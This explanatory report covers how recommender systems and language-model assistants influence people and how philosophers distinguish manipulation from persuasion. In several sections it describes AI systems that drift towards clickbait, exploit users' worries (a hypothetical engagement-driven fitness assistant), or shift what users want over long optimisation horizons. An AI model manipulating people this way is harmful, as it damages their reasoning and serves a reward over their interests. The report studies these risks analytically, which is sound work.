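# Machine-learning systems that influence people: from recommendation to manipulation, where the line falls and who decides

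## How a learning system comes to influence people

Machine-learning systems are programs that improve at a task by finding patterns in data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Companies use them to pick the films on a streaming service's front page, order the posts in a social media feed, match advertisements to the people most likely to respond, and run chatbots that answer questions, argue a case or keep someone company. All of these uses influence people. Much of that influence is harmless, and it is often useful, since nobody could search a catalogue of a billion videos unaided. People disagree about which kinds of influence harm or wrong people, what the law should forbid, and who should decide.

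### Basic terms

*Influence* is any effect that one person or system has on what another believes, wants, feels or does. The word does not imply wrongdoing. For example, a passenger who warns a driver of an obstacle in the road influences the driver. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) takes this example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

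*Rational persuasion* is influence through reasons and evidence that the other person can examine and reject. For example, a doctor might explain what exercise does for the heart and let the patient weigh the information. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) gives a similar example with a chatbot and describes this kind of influence as generally unproblematic, though it acknowledges that good reasons can sometimes lead a person to harm.

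A *nudge* steers a choice by changing how the options are presented, without removing any of them or changing the incentives much. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level nudges customers towards it, but they can still buy cake at the same price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a more troubling example. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die, although the two figures state the same fact.

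*Deception* is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. A man who wants company at the beach deceives his friend if he says the weather there is lovely when he knows it is raining. *Coercion* uses threats or constraints that a person can't reasonably be expected to resist, as when a mugger demands a wallet at knifepoint.

Philosophers dispute the definition of *manipulation*. They usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but people ordinarily use the word for guilt trips, nagging, flattery and sulking, and it is hard to say what these have in common. Philosophers also disagree about whether nudges count as manipulation.

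The everyday cases involve a person with an intention, which makes them an awkward fit for software. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can produce a plausible falsehood without intending anyone to believe it. The Cardiff University post suggests looking instead at what a system optimises for. YouTube's recommendations are optimised to keep people watching, whether or not anything in the machine intends it. The closest thing a learning system has to a purpose is its *reward*, the quantity its designers train it to increase.

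### The learning loop

A *recommender system* is software that predicts which items a person will respond to, and selects or orders items accordingly. It learns in a cycle:

1. The system picks an action, such as which headline to show.
2. The person responds by clicking, watching, buying or leaving.
3. The system records the response as a reward.
4. The system updates its model of what people respond to, and the cycle starts again.

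Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed an early learning system that chose articles for the news box on Yahoo's front page. For each visit, their algorithm takes in a description of the visitor and of every available article, picks one article, and receives a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An article's expected payoff is therefore its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click. On a log of more than 33 million events, the algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored these descriptions. That gain came from *personalisation*, fitting what a system shows or says to data about the individual.

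The algorithm receives a payoff only for the article it showed, so it learns nothing about the ones it left out. It therefore occasionally has to show an article that looks second best, to find out whether it really is. Engineers call this exploration, and it makes every user, in a small way, the subject of an experiment.

*Engagement* is measured use, including clicks, watching time, replies and return visits. Current systems combine several of these measures. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Its recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and predicts how long the user would watch each one and whether they would like or share it. It then adds these predictions into a single score, weighting each according to the platform's business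 goals. It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone, and a typical user gets through about 400 videos a day.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a reward based mostly on playing time at Kuaishou, another Chinese video company. The system compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user played earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a batch on this measure count as +1, a video that draws a "dislike" counts as −1, and everything else counts as 0. A video can therefore count as +1 even if the user felt worse after watching it to the end, as long as they didn't press "dislike".

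The choice of reward affects what users do. The OneRec Team also tried a reward that combined several goals. On the main Kuaishou app, it raised comments by about 15% over the previous system, compared with about 1% for the playing-time reward. The playing-time reward did slightly better on time spent in the app, which the company treats as its most important measure.

A loop of this kind can also influence people in ways nobody planned. In 2022 the platform that Luo and colleagues studied had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the system raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had been shown one. Only about 18% of this group received a video. Even so, late-night use across the whole group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and in the eighth week afterwards it was still 3.6% higher than in the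 comparison group.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders revealed a taste for celebrity videos that the recommender had been under-serving. The recommender learned from the responses and moved people's feeds towards related entertainment, such as games and anime. A rival explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements and changed viewers' tastes. Luo and colleagues dispute this, partly because of how recommendations shifted across 38 categories of video, but a recommender that follows people's tastes would also shift its recommendations if the reminders had changed those tastes. The random assignment makes the lasting effect hard to doubt, but its cause is less certain.

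### When the reward depends on what people do

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, put the loop into the language of decision theory. Their subject is the software agent, meaning a program that has a model of its surroundings, acts on the model to reach a goal, and revises it with experience. Here the surroundings include a human being, and the agent earns its reward only when that person does something: clicks, buys, exercises. Such an agent gains by steering the person. For each action open to it, the agent has an expected utility:

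EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) · U(a, sⱼ)

Here a is one action from the set A of available actions, such as showing a certain video. The current state of the agent's surroundings is sᵢ, which in practice is what the system has on record about the user at this moment. Each sⱼ is a possible next state, such as "the user clicks" or "the user leaves", and Σⱼ means adding up over all n of these states. P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) is the probability of reaching sⱼ if the agent takes action a in state sᵢ. U(a, sⱼ) is the utility, a number for how much that result is worth to the agent. EU(a, sᵢ) is therefore the average utility of the action, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The agent takes the action in A with the highest EU.

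Working systems seldom calculate the whole sum, and instead rely on learned shortcuts that come close to the same answer. But the formula distinguishes the predictions, P, which the system learns, from the utility function, U, which designers choose, normally to suit whoever deploys the system. The user's own utility function enters the agent's calculation only so far as it affects what the user does.

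Burr and colleagues distinguish four ways of steering.

In *trading*, the system offers the user something that benefits both sides. For example, a news site shows a reader articles she will value as a means of getting clicks, since readers click on articles they value.

*Nudging* influences people through their biases and mental shortcuts. The system might attach a stirring picture to an item, or show that the user's friends have shared it. Nudging may leave the user better or worse off.

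*Deceiving* changes what the user believes about the options. The usual case is clickbait, a headline that promises what the article does not contain.

*Coercing* takes options away or attaches conditions to them, as when a promotional video has no skip button or users must give personal data before they can enter.

Some of these labels stretch ordinary usage. A person faced with an unskippable video can close the page, and Burr and colleagues call this case mild. They see a harder case in a German antitrust action against Facebook, which raised the question of whether Facebook's popularity left people any real choice about its data-collection terms. They also use "nudge" more broadly than Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term and held that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Thaler and Sunstein recommended nudges as a way to help people choose better, whereas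 a system that learns its nudges from clicks has no such aim built in.

The system also has no built-in preference among the four. If each click earns a reward of 1, a click on a misleading headline earns as much as a click that follows from an honest trade. Unless the designers add a penalty, the system will drift towards whichever gets more clicks.

### A worked example

Suppose that a system must choose one of two items to show. People click item A 10% of the times they see it, and each click benefits the person by 5 units on some scale. They click item B 20% of the time, and each click benefits the person by 1 unit. The system earns a reward of 1 for any click.

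| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 20% |
| Worth to the user of each click | 5 | 1 |
| System's expected reward per showing | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| User's expected benefit per showing | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The system shows B. Over a thousand showings, it gets 200 clicks instead of 100, but its users get a total of 200 units of benefit instead of 500. Each click on B would have to give users 2.5 units of benefit for the total to reach 500.

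Nobody in the example lies. Item B may be labeled honestly, and the system's predictions are exactly right. More data would not help, because the log does not contain the numbers 5 and 1, and a click on A looks the same there as a click on B. Further exploration would only add evidence that B gets more clicks.

Engineers know that a click does not show that the viewer was satisfied afterwards. *MTRec* (2025) makes this point about a video platform with tens of millions of daily users, whose recommender had learned from clicks alone. The researchers added a training signal to bring the recommender closer to users' actual preferences, and average viewing time rose by about 7%. Viewing time is a better measure than clicks, but it is still a measure of engagement, and people can watch for a long time and wish they hadn't.

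It is hard to establish how often real systems resemble the example. Burr and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini used records of the most-clicked stories to train a program that scores how appealing an article looks. They then ranked 33 news outlets by their appeal to the BBC's own audience. Three tabloids, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun, ranked above the BBC, even though these readers had gone to the BBC. Burr and colleagues suspect that systems of this sort learn what people "cannot resist" and miss what they want. The experiment supports this suspicion only loosely, because the program used only titles and short descriptions and its scores describe an average reader. Someone who enjoys a lurid headline now and then may still have good reasons for choosing a sober newspaper, but a log of clicks doesn't record those reasons.

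### Four steps by which influence grows

What a system can do to people depends on the set of actions A available to it and on how much information it has about each person, and both have grown.

The simplest systems select and order existing items, such as films, songs and articles. This already gives them considerable power on a platform where most people see only what the feed shows them, but every item was made by a person and can be seen by others.

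A system has more influence when it tailors its choices to a person's inferred traits or state. *Profiling* means inferring a person's traits, state or likely behaviour from data about them. A company may group its users by age and income, past purchases, or personality and mood. Users need not disclose any of this, since patterns of "likes" correlate with political views, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Burr and colleagues report that game developers can also monitor players' attention and adjust a game just before players lose interest and quit. The data that reveal a person's needs also reveal weaknesses, and the system cannot distinguish the two from behaviour alone.

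The next step is writing the message. With a language model, A expands from a catalogue to any sentence the model can produce. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement. The assistant might leave out the risks of exercising too much, or play on a user's worries about his body to keep him working out until he injures himself. Such a message may be written for one reader on one occasion, so outsiders have little chance of noticing it.

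The last case is a continuing conversation, in which the system gets feedback with every reply. The user volunteers information that a profiler would have to guess, and the system can answer objections and replace a failing argument. Gabriel and colleagues point out that dialogue lets software use many kinds of influence that only people used to have, including flattery, guilt-tripping and the authority of seeming knowledgeable. Much of their evidence comes from studies of people influencing other people, and they describe what assistants could do "in theory". A conversation can also last for months. If the system's reward covers all of those months and not just the next reply, the system can earn more reward by changing what the person will want later.

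## What separates manipulation from persuasion, and how influence can be ranked

A system that changes what a person will want later sounds manipulative, but so do some much milder systems. Each main philosophical account of manipulation identifies a different feature of influence that people object to. No account is generally accepted, but the features can still serve as measures for comparing applications.

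Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives an invented case for testing accounts of manipulation. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest by how long people watch videos and how often they click on advertisements. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. Both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer foresaw none of this. Something seems to have manipulated the second group, although nobody set out to do so.

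### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and that person doesn't notice and couldn't easily find out by trying. Persuasion and coercion are open, so people who hear an argument or face a threat usually know what the other side is trying to do. People who learn of a hidden influence afterwards feel "played".

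Susser's *Invisible Influence* takes the example of a fitness app from research by Sax and colleagues. When the Garmin Connect app detects that a user has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline beside a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits". One of the ten is an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Users who don't recognise it as an advertisement will judge it as health advice.

But plenty of manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't hide the method or the aim. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) collects several such cases. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Mike thinks New York is dangerous and doesn't want his daughter Janice to go there on holiday. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may see what he is doing. In an example of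 Klenk's own, an online marketing expert called Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. But Zaire took the advertisements into account and was still moved by them. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If a buyer sees through a car salesman's appeal to his pride, the view implies that the salesman didn't manipulate him, although the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. Defenders could say that trying to hide the influence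 is enough for manipulation, but the nagging teenager doesn't try to hide it.

The video algorithm doesn't meet this definition, because the definition requires an intention. Without that requirement it would, since viewers don't know why the clips keep coming, but so would much harmless software. Susser points out that people stop noticing any tool they have learned to use, as someone hammering pays attention to the nail and forgets the hammer. If most technology is hidden in this sense, we can't identify the bad cases by hiddenness alone.

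Some defenders of nudges argue that a cafeteria manager who deliberately puts fruit at eye level does nothing manipulative, because something has to go there. The same defence would cover any feed, since a feed has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones takes advantage of the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Jones is still to blame, even though some bumping was inevitable.

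### Damage to reasoning

Other philosophers look at how manipulation affects a person's thinking. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options intact but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The purest case would be a subliminal message that made a cinema audience buy Coke without any thought.

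If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, very little counts as manipulation. Even subliminal advertising probably doesn't do that, and Janice is still thinking when she cancels her trip. But if manipulation is any influence that works by something other than reasons, too much counts. It would include dressing up for a job interview to make a good impression, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like, yet few people would call this manipulation. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking raise the same problem, because they can influence people who learn nothing new from them.

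Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo look for an account between these extremes. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses the person's rationality. On Renzo's account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The victim still reasons, but in a way that serves the manipulator. By this standard, the candidate who wears a good suit to the interview isn't necessarily manipulating the interviewer, because the candidate may not be trying to make the interviewer choose badly. The account leaves open which reasons count. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes has a reason to buy them and, in another sense, a strong reason not to, and an advertisement could appeal to the first while obscuring the second.

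Gorin's and Renzo's definitions of manipulation both require intention, so the video algorithm again doesn't qualify. Its viewers can still suffer the damage Gorin and Renzo describe. Suppose a woman watches dozens of clips out of disgust and then buys a gun because insurrection seems close. Her sense of the danger comes from the clips that held her attention, and the danger itself may not have changed.

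### Trickery and pressure

Deception gives people false beliefs. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, extends the idea to other states of mind. On this view, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what is relevant, and emotions ought to suit the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals. Shakespeare's Iago is the model manipulator because he gives Othello false beliefs as well as suspicions and a jealousy that the facts don't warrant.

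Supporters of the trickery view disagree about whose standards apply. Imagine a man who honestly but wrongly believes that his neighbour's ladder is about to break and frightens her out of using it. Her fear is appropriate by his standards, so by those standards he has not tricked her, but it is baseless by an objective standard. The choice matters for software, which has no standards of its own. Under Barnhill's definition, manipulation involves influencing people's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals, typically against the people's interests. The definition does not mention an attempt, so as worded it could apply to the video algorithm if the clips left viewers more frightened than they had reason to be.

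Defining manipulation as trickery, though, leaves out nagging and peer pressure. Friends who threaten to drop a boy unless he smokes may mean it, and his fear of losing them may be appropriate.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe this other kind of manipulation in their 1986 work on medical consent. In their example, a patient isn't convinced he should take a drug, but his doctor makes clear that a refusal will be upsetting. The patient feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms, so he agrees. He could have refused, but only with difficulty. Joel Feinberg similarly arranges influence on a "spectrum of force", which runs from compulsion through coercion and manipulation to persuasion, enticement and simple requests.

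Iago can manipulate Othello by misleading him, without any threat, so manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. Most writers in this group accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Pressure can also be unintentional, as when an app is hard to leave even though nobody planned it that way. The video algorithm is troubling even though it applies hardly any pressure, since viewers can scroll on whenever they like.

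### Mistakes and carelessness

Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why people use one word for both. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery leads them to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure leads them to make an *akratic* choice, meaning one that goes against their own better judgement. For example, a father might give in to nagging and buy a phone while still thinking that he shouldn't.

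It is less clear that pressure always works this way. Another father, nagged just as hard by his daughter, might reasonably decide that a month of peace is worth the price of a phone, and he would not be making a mistake. The account does fit some viewers of the insurrection videos, who keep watching after they have judged that they should stop. Whether the algorithm manipulates them depends on whether manipulation must be an attempt, as it was in Noggle's earlier account.

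Klenk shifts attention from what manipulators do to what they fail to care about. On this account, manipulation is careless influence and has two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

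On Klenk's account, manipulators are careless about whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the person they influence. A parent may care a great deal whether a child has good reason to wear a coat, and still say whatever gets the coat on fastest. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but adds that manipulating people in this sense is often permissible. The account also covers influence that isn't hidden. The marketers who aim baby products at Zaire don't care whether their advertisements reveal any reason to have a child, so the advertising counts as manipulation even though she knows this.

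In a separate paper, Klenk argues that the algorithms behind social media news feeds manipulate people because they do not intend their means of influence to reveal reasons to users. If a reward can stand in for an aim, the video algorithm meets both conditions. It was trained to hold attention, and its reward doesn't depend on whether a video gives anyone a reason to watch. But the same is true of an algorithm that is rewarded for clicks and gets them by suggesting excellent articles. An account that classifies both as manipulative may be right about what the word means, but it gives no way to tell which is worse.

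### Manipulation by degrees

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, gives up the search for a definition. Cohen treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, a concept that applies through a set of overlapping criteria, none of which is necessary. The ten criteria are:

- the kind of intention behind the influence, and how intense it is (two criteria);
- getting into the target's head;
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability;
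- bypassing or subverting rational control;
- a lack of transparency;
- the effect on the target;
- acting for the influencer's own sake;
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan;
- influencing someone in a setting where people expect little influence.

The more of these features a case has, the closer it is to a typical example of manipulation. Many of the features also vary in degree, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. Iago's case has nearly all of them. The video algorithm lacks an intention in the ordinary sense, but its methods are hidden and it exploits viewers' weakness for alarming material. So on Cohen's approach, a system without intentions can come fairly close to the typical case.

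Cohen counts as manipulation much that people welcome, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go more smoothly, and denies that manipulation is typically bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people usually mean "manipulative" as a criticism. The dispute continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with comments by four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

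### When nobody intends the effect

Most of the definitions mention an intention or an attempt. That intention is hard to find in the engineer in the Instagram case, who expected people to see videos they would have liked anyway. Dropping the requirement would make manipulation any influence that bypasses someone's reasoning, which is too broad, as an example in the Cardiff University post shows. Daniel, three months sober, has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated Daniel, even though the stranger's appearance bypassed his reasoning.

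The post adds the condition that the influence must tend to bypass people's reasoning, and that this tendency must partly explain why the influence is there. No effect on Daniel explains the stranger's appearance, but the algorithm shows insurrection videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

The condition suits learning systems well, because training on past responses can link what a system shows to its effect on people. When a recommender first shows an upsetting clip while exploring, the clip's effect on people can't explain the choice, because the system has no data on that effect yet. By the thousandth showing, the effect can explain the choice, because the system has been trained on earlier viewers' responses.

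Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, draw a similar distinction with a definition of intent that does not require a mind. They say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. They want to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do something manipulative by chance. They stress that designers are responsible in either case.

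The Cardiff condition may still count too much as manipulation. Radio stations play a catchy tune because it sticks in people's heads, and their reasoning plays no part in that, but it would be odd to call the tune manipulative. Applying the condition also requires knowing how much people would rationally have chosen to watch, which logs of their behaviour don't record.

Even between people, manipulation may not need a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels have neglected her, and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. With software, the recklessness would belong to the people who build it. On one option that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an algorithm is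 manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative ways of dealing with users, so an engineer's surprise at the result would be no excuse.

### Why a single line cannot rank applications

Feinberg's spectrum is an example of the *continuum model*, a popular way of thinking about influence that puts rational persuasion at one end of a line, coercion at the other and manipulation in between. The model would make ranking simple, since each application would have one place on the line.

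Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) gives two reasons to reject the model. First, people dispute what both end points mean. Psychologists often use "persuasion" for influence of any kind, while philosophers usually use it to mean argument. Second, some things between the end points are not manipulation, such as dressing up for an interview, so knowing that an application falls somewhere in the middle tells us little about it.

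For ranking there is a further problem, which is that deceit and pressure vary independently. A robber with a real knife tells no lies. A forged appeal from a charity may apply no pressure at all. Suppose that someone scores two practices from 0 to 10 on each count:

| | Deceit | Pressure | Equal weights | Pressure counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged charity appeal | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Subscription that is very hard to cancel | 1 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

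The forged appeal scores worse when the criteria are weighted equally, but the subscription scores worse when pressure counts double. Any single score contains a hidden decision about how much deceit matters compared with pressure, and people can reasonably disagree about it. One practice can be ranked worse than another without weights only if it is at least as bad on every criterion and worse on at least one.

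Some philosophers classify influence along more than one dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a two-dimensional space bounded by rational persuasion, outright lying and coercion. It attributes a similar approach to Sapir Handelman, with a third dimension for how much control the influence exerts. The added dimensions are an improvement, but they still leave out differences between machine-learning systems, such as whether a system uses what it knows about the individual and whose interests its reward serves.

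### Two frameworks for algorithms

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, searched the literature for reasons why influence might be unethical and grouped what they found under five headings:

- *Secrecy.* The person doesn't fully know that someone intends to influence them, or by what means.
- *Harm.* The influence causes harm.
- *Agency.* It removes options, attaches costs or offers to a choice, happens without consent, bypasses reason, or is hard to resist.
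- *Privacy.* It relies on breaking an understood agreement about personal information, or on mass surveillance.
- *Exogeneity.* It puts other people's interests ahead of those of the person influenced, or gives one group power over another.

The complaint under the last heading is that someone else's interests came before those of the person being influenced. For example, a third party might rig a recommender system to favour a political candidate who does not represent the interests of the users being swayed. Profiting from influence doesn't necessarily wrong anyone, and a person can be wronged without ending up worse off.

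The framework is a checklist for designers, and acceptable practices can match individual items on it. A salary is an offer attached to a choice, a surgeon's cut causes harm, and people who follow a recipe give up some agency because they want a good dinner. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss such exceptions and acknowledge that their categories overlap. The checklist doesn't record how strongly a product matches an item, so two products that match the same items could still differ greatly.

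Carroll and colleagues use four axes to characterize manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It won't necessarily act on that incentive, since it may lack the data or the capacity. A system can also behave manipulatively without such an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative passages in its training text.

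Intent is harder still to establish, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. But if a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, even a system that stumbled on a covert and harmful action while exploring would count as a manipulator.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Zaire's case doesn't fit this argument, because she knows about the advertisements and hasn't agreed to them, but nobody is coercing her.

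Judging whether a recommender has harmed someone requires comparing them with how they would otherwise have turned out. The person's starting point is a poor baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when they read the news and learn something. A better baseline might be how they would have changed without the recommender. But that could mean a feed in random or date order, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all, and each gives a different answer. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn would be manipulative, even though its purpose is to change what students believe.

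### Six measures of influence

The measures below draw on all these accounts, but the combination is this report's own. It is a working tool for comparing applications, not a definition of manipulation.

**Hiddenness** comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. The SHAPE framework distinguishes secret intentions from secret means, which allows for a middle grade, since users may know that a company built its feed to keep them watching but not how the feed does it. Hiddenness is hard to test because, as Carroll and colleagues note, asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

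The idea of **damage to reasoning** comes from Raz, Gorin and Renzo, and from the trickery accounts. Such damage can occur openly. Susser recounts that Uber once showed its drivers a coloured map of areas where fares were rising, along with the exact increase. In October 2015 the company removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers could still see the map, but it encouraged them to travel towards higher fares that the app no longer specified or guaranteed.

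The category of **pressure** draws on Faden, Beauchamp and King, and on the costs and offers in the SHAPE framework. It includes wasted time and effort as well as threats, and becomes coercion at the top of the scale.

**Use of individual weakness** comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's idea of targeting vulnerabilities and is also one of Cohen's ten criteria. Susser gives the example of a cafeteria that rearranges itself for each person who walks in. Personalisation alone isn't enough for a high score, since learning that someone likes chess reveals an interest, not a weakness. The SHAPE framework's concern with privacy also applies here, since personal data reveals such weaknesses.

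A **conflict of interest** exists when the system's reward can rise while the user's benefit falls. Profit alone does not create one, since a company may earn money from a mathematics tutor that teaches well. This criterion comes from exogeneity in the SHAPE framework, and Cohen similarly asks whether the influencer acts for his own sake.

**Depth of change** depends on whether the influence alters a single choice, a belief, a habit or a preference. This measure draws on Carroll and colleagues, who consider changes to behaviour, beliefs, preferences and psychological states. They also stress the *optimisation horizon*, how far ahead a system counts reward when it chooses what to do now. A recommender can't make anyone addicted in one step, but one that optimises over many steps could try to move a user there gradually. Philosophers of free will use "manipulation" for a change deeper than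 a changed preference, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states.

| Measure | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiddenness | A label gives the sponsor and the reason an item appears | Users know that a feed is built to hold them, but not how | An advertisement poses as health advice |
| Damage to reasoning | A table compares two products accurately | A true figure appears in whichever wording sways people most | A false belief or baseless fear drives the decision |
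| Pressure | People can ignore a suggestion at no cost | Cancelling takes an hour, or an app pleads every day | Refusing would cost someone their livelihood |
| Use of individual weakness | Everyone sees the same arrangement | A seller uses the biases common in a broad group, such as first-time buyers | A lender reaches people just as they become desperate for money |
| Conflict of interest | A tutor program earns reward when students learn what they wanted to learn | A news site earns reward for clicks, which readers often value | An app earns reward for hours that users wish they had spent elsewhere |
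| Depth of change | A choice, such as today's lunch | A belief or a habit | A lasting change in what someone wants |

The table leaves out two of Carroll and colleagues' axes, intent and harm. It omits intent because nobody can yet measure it reliably, and because a system can do the same thing to a person with or without it. Harm is left out because it depends on what a system steers people towards, and on contested judgements about what is good for them. Strong influence can be benign, as when an app helps a patient break a habit at his request.

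The grades are judgements, and the measures overlap because hiding an influence often makes it easier to damage someone's reasoning. Depth is an especially rough measure, since a false belief about a medicine can matter far more than a new taste in music. Adding the six grades together would again require deciding how much each should count, so each application needs a profile of separate grades instead of a total.

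The Instagram algorithm scores in the middle on hiddenness, because users can guess that the app is built to hold their attention but not that it does so through disgust. Damage to reasoning is high for viewers who come away with a baseless fear. The algorithm applies little pressure and makes little use of individual weakness, since it shows the same kind of material to people of every political persuasion. The conflict of interest is high for viewers who wish they had stopped watching. The depth of its influence varies by viewer, from watching one more clip to a lasting desire to own a gun. The nagging teenager has almost the opposite profile, hiding nothing, applying a good deal of pressure, and using detailed knowledge of one parent's weak points.

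## Recommending films, music and goods

Film recommendations steer a great deal of behaviour, though few people worry about them as they might about a feed of insurrection videos. A viewer can ignore a suggested thriller, and the worst likely result of watching it is a wasted evening. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) attributes 80% of Netflix's nearly 97 billion viewing hours to recommendations, which it defines as the titles on each user's personalised homepage. The 80% figure appears to come from a 2015 account of the system. It also doesn't show what people would have watched otherwise, since someone who already wants a particular film may start it from the homepage.

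The benefits are easiest to see where tastes differ. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, ran an online experiment in which people earned money by choosing products that suited them. Average ratings raised earnings when everyone ranked the products alike. When tastes differed, average ratings only shifted earnings towards whichever type of buyer the early ratings favoured, and algorithmic recommendations did better. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that most of the extra viewing Netflix gains from recommendations comes from matching titles to people rather than simply showing them titles. Five of the researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the study measured viewing, not how people felt afterwards.

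### How collaborative filtering works

The classic technique is *collaborative filtering*, which predicts how someone will respond to an item from the responses of other people. It needs no description of the item. Suppose that four people have rated some films from 1 to 5 stars, and the system has to predict what Ana will think of *Arrival*:

| | *Alien* | *Amélie* | *Titanic* | *Arrival* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
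| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The system first measures how closely each person's tastes match Ana's. Each person's average rating for the first three films is 3, and the system rewrites the ratings as differences from that average. Ana's become +2, 0 and −2, and Ben's become +1, 0 and −1. Ben's ratings are less extreme than Ana's, but he likes and dislikes the same films, so the correlation between them is 1, the highest possible. Chloe partly agrees with Ana, with a correlation of 0.5. Dev has exactly the opposite tastes, with a correlation of −1.

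The system then combines their opinions of *Arrival*:

predicted rating = m + Σ w(r − m′) / Σ|w|

Here m is Ana's average, r is another person's rating of *Arrival*, m′ is that person's average, and w is that person's correlation with Ana. Dividing by the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, keeps the answer on a sensible scale. For Ana this gives:

3 + [1 × (5 − 3) + 0.5 × (2 − 3) + (−1) × (2 − 3)] / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 3 + 2.5/2.5 = 4

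The plain average of the other three ratings is 3. The prediction for Ana is higher because Ben loved the film and Dev, who dislikes what she likes, did not.

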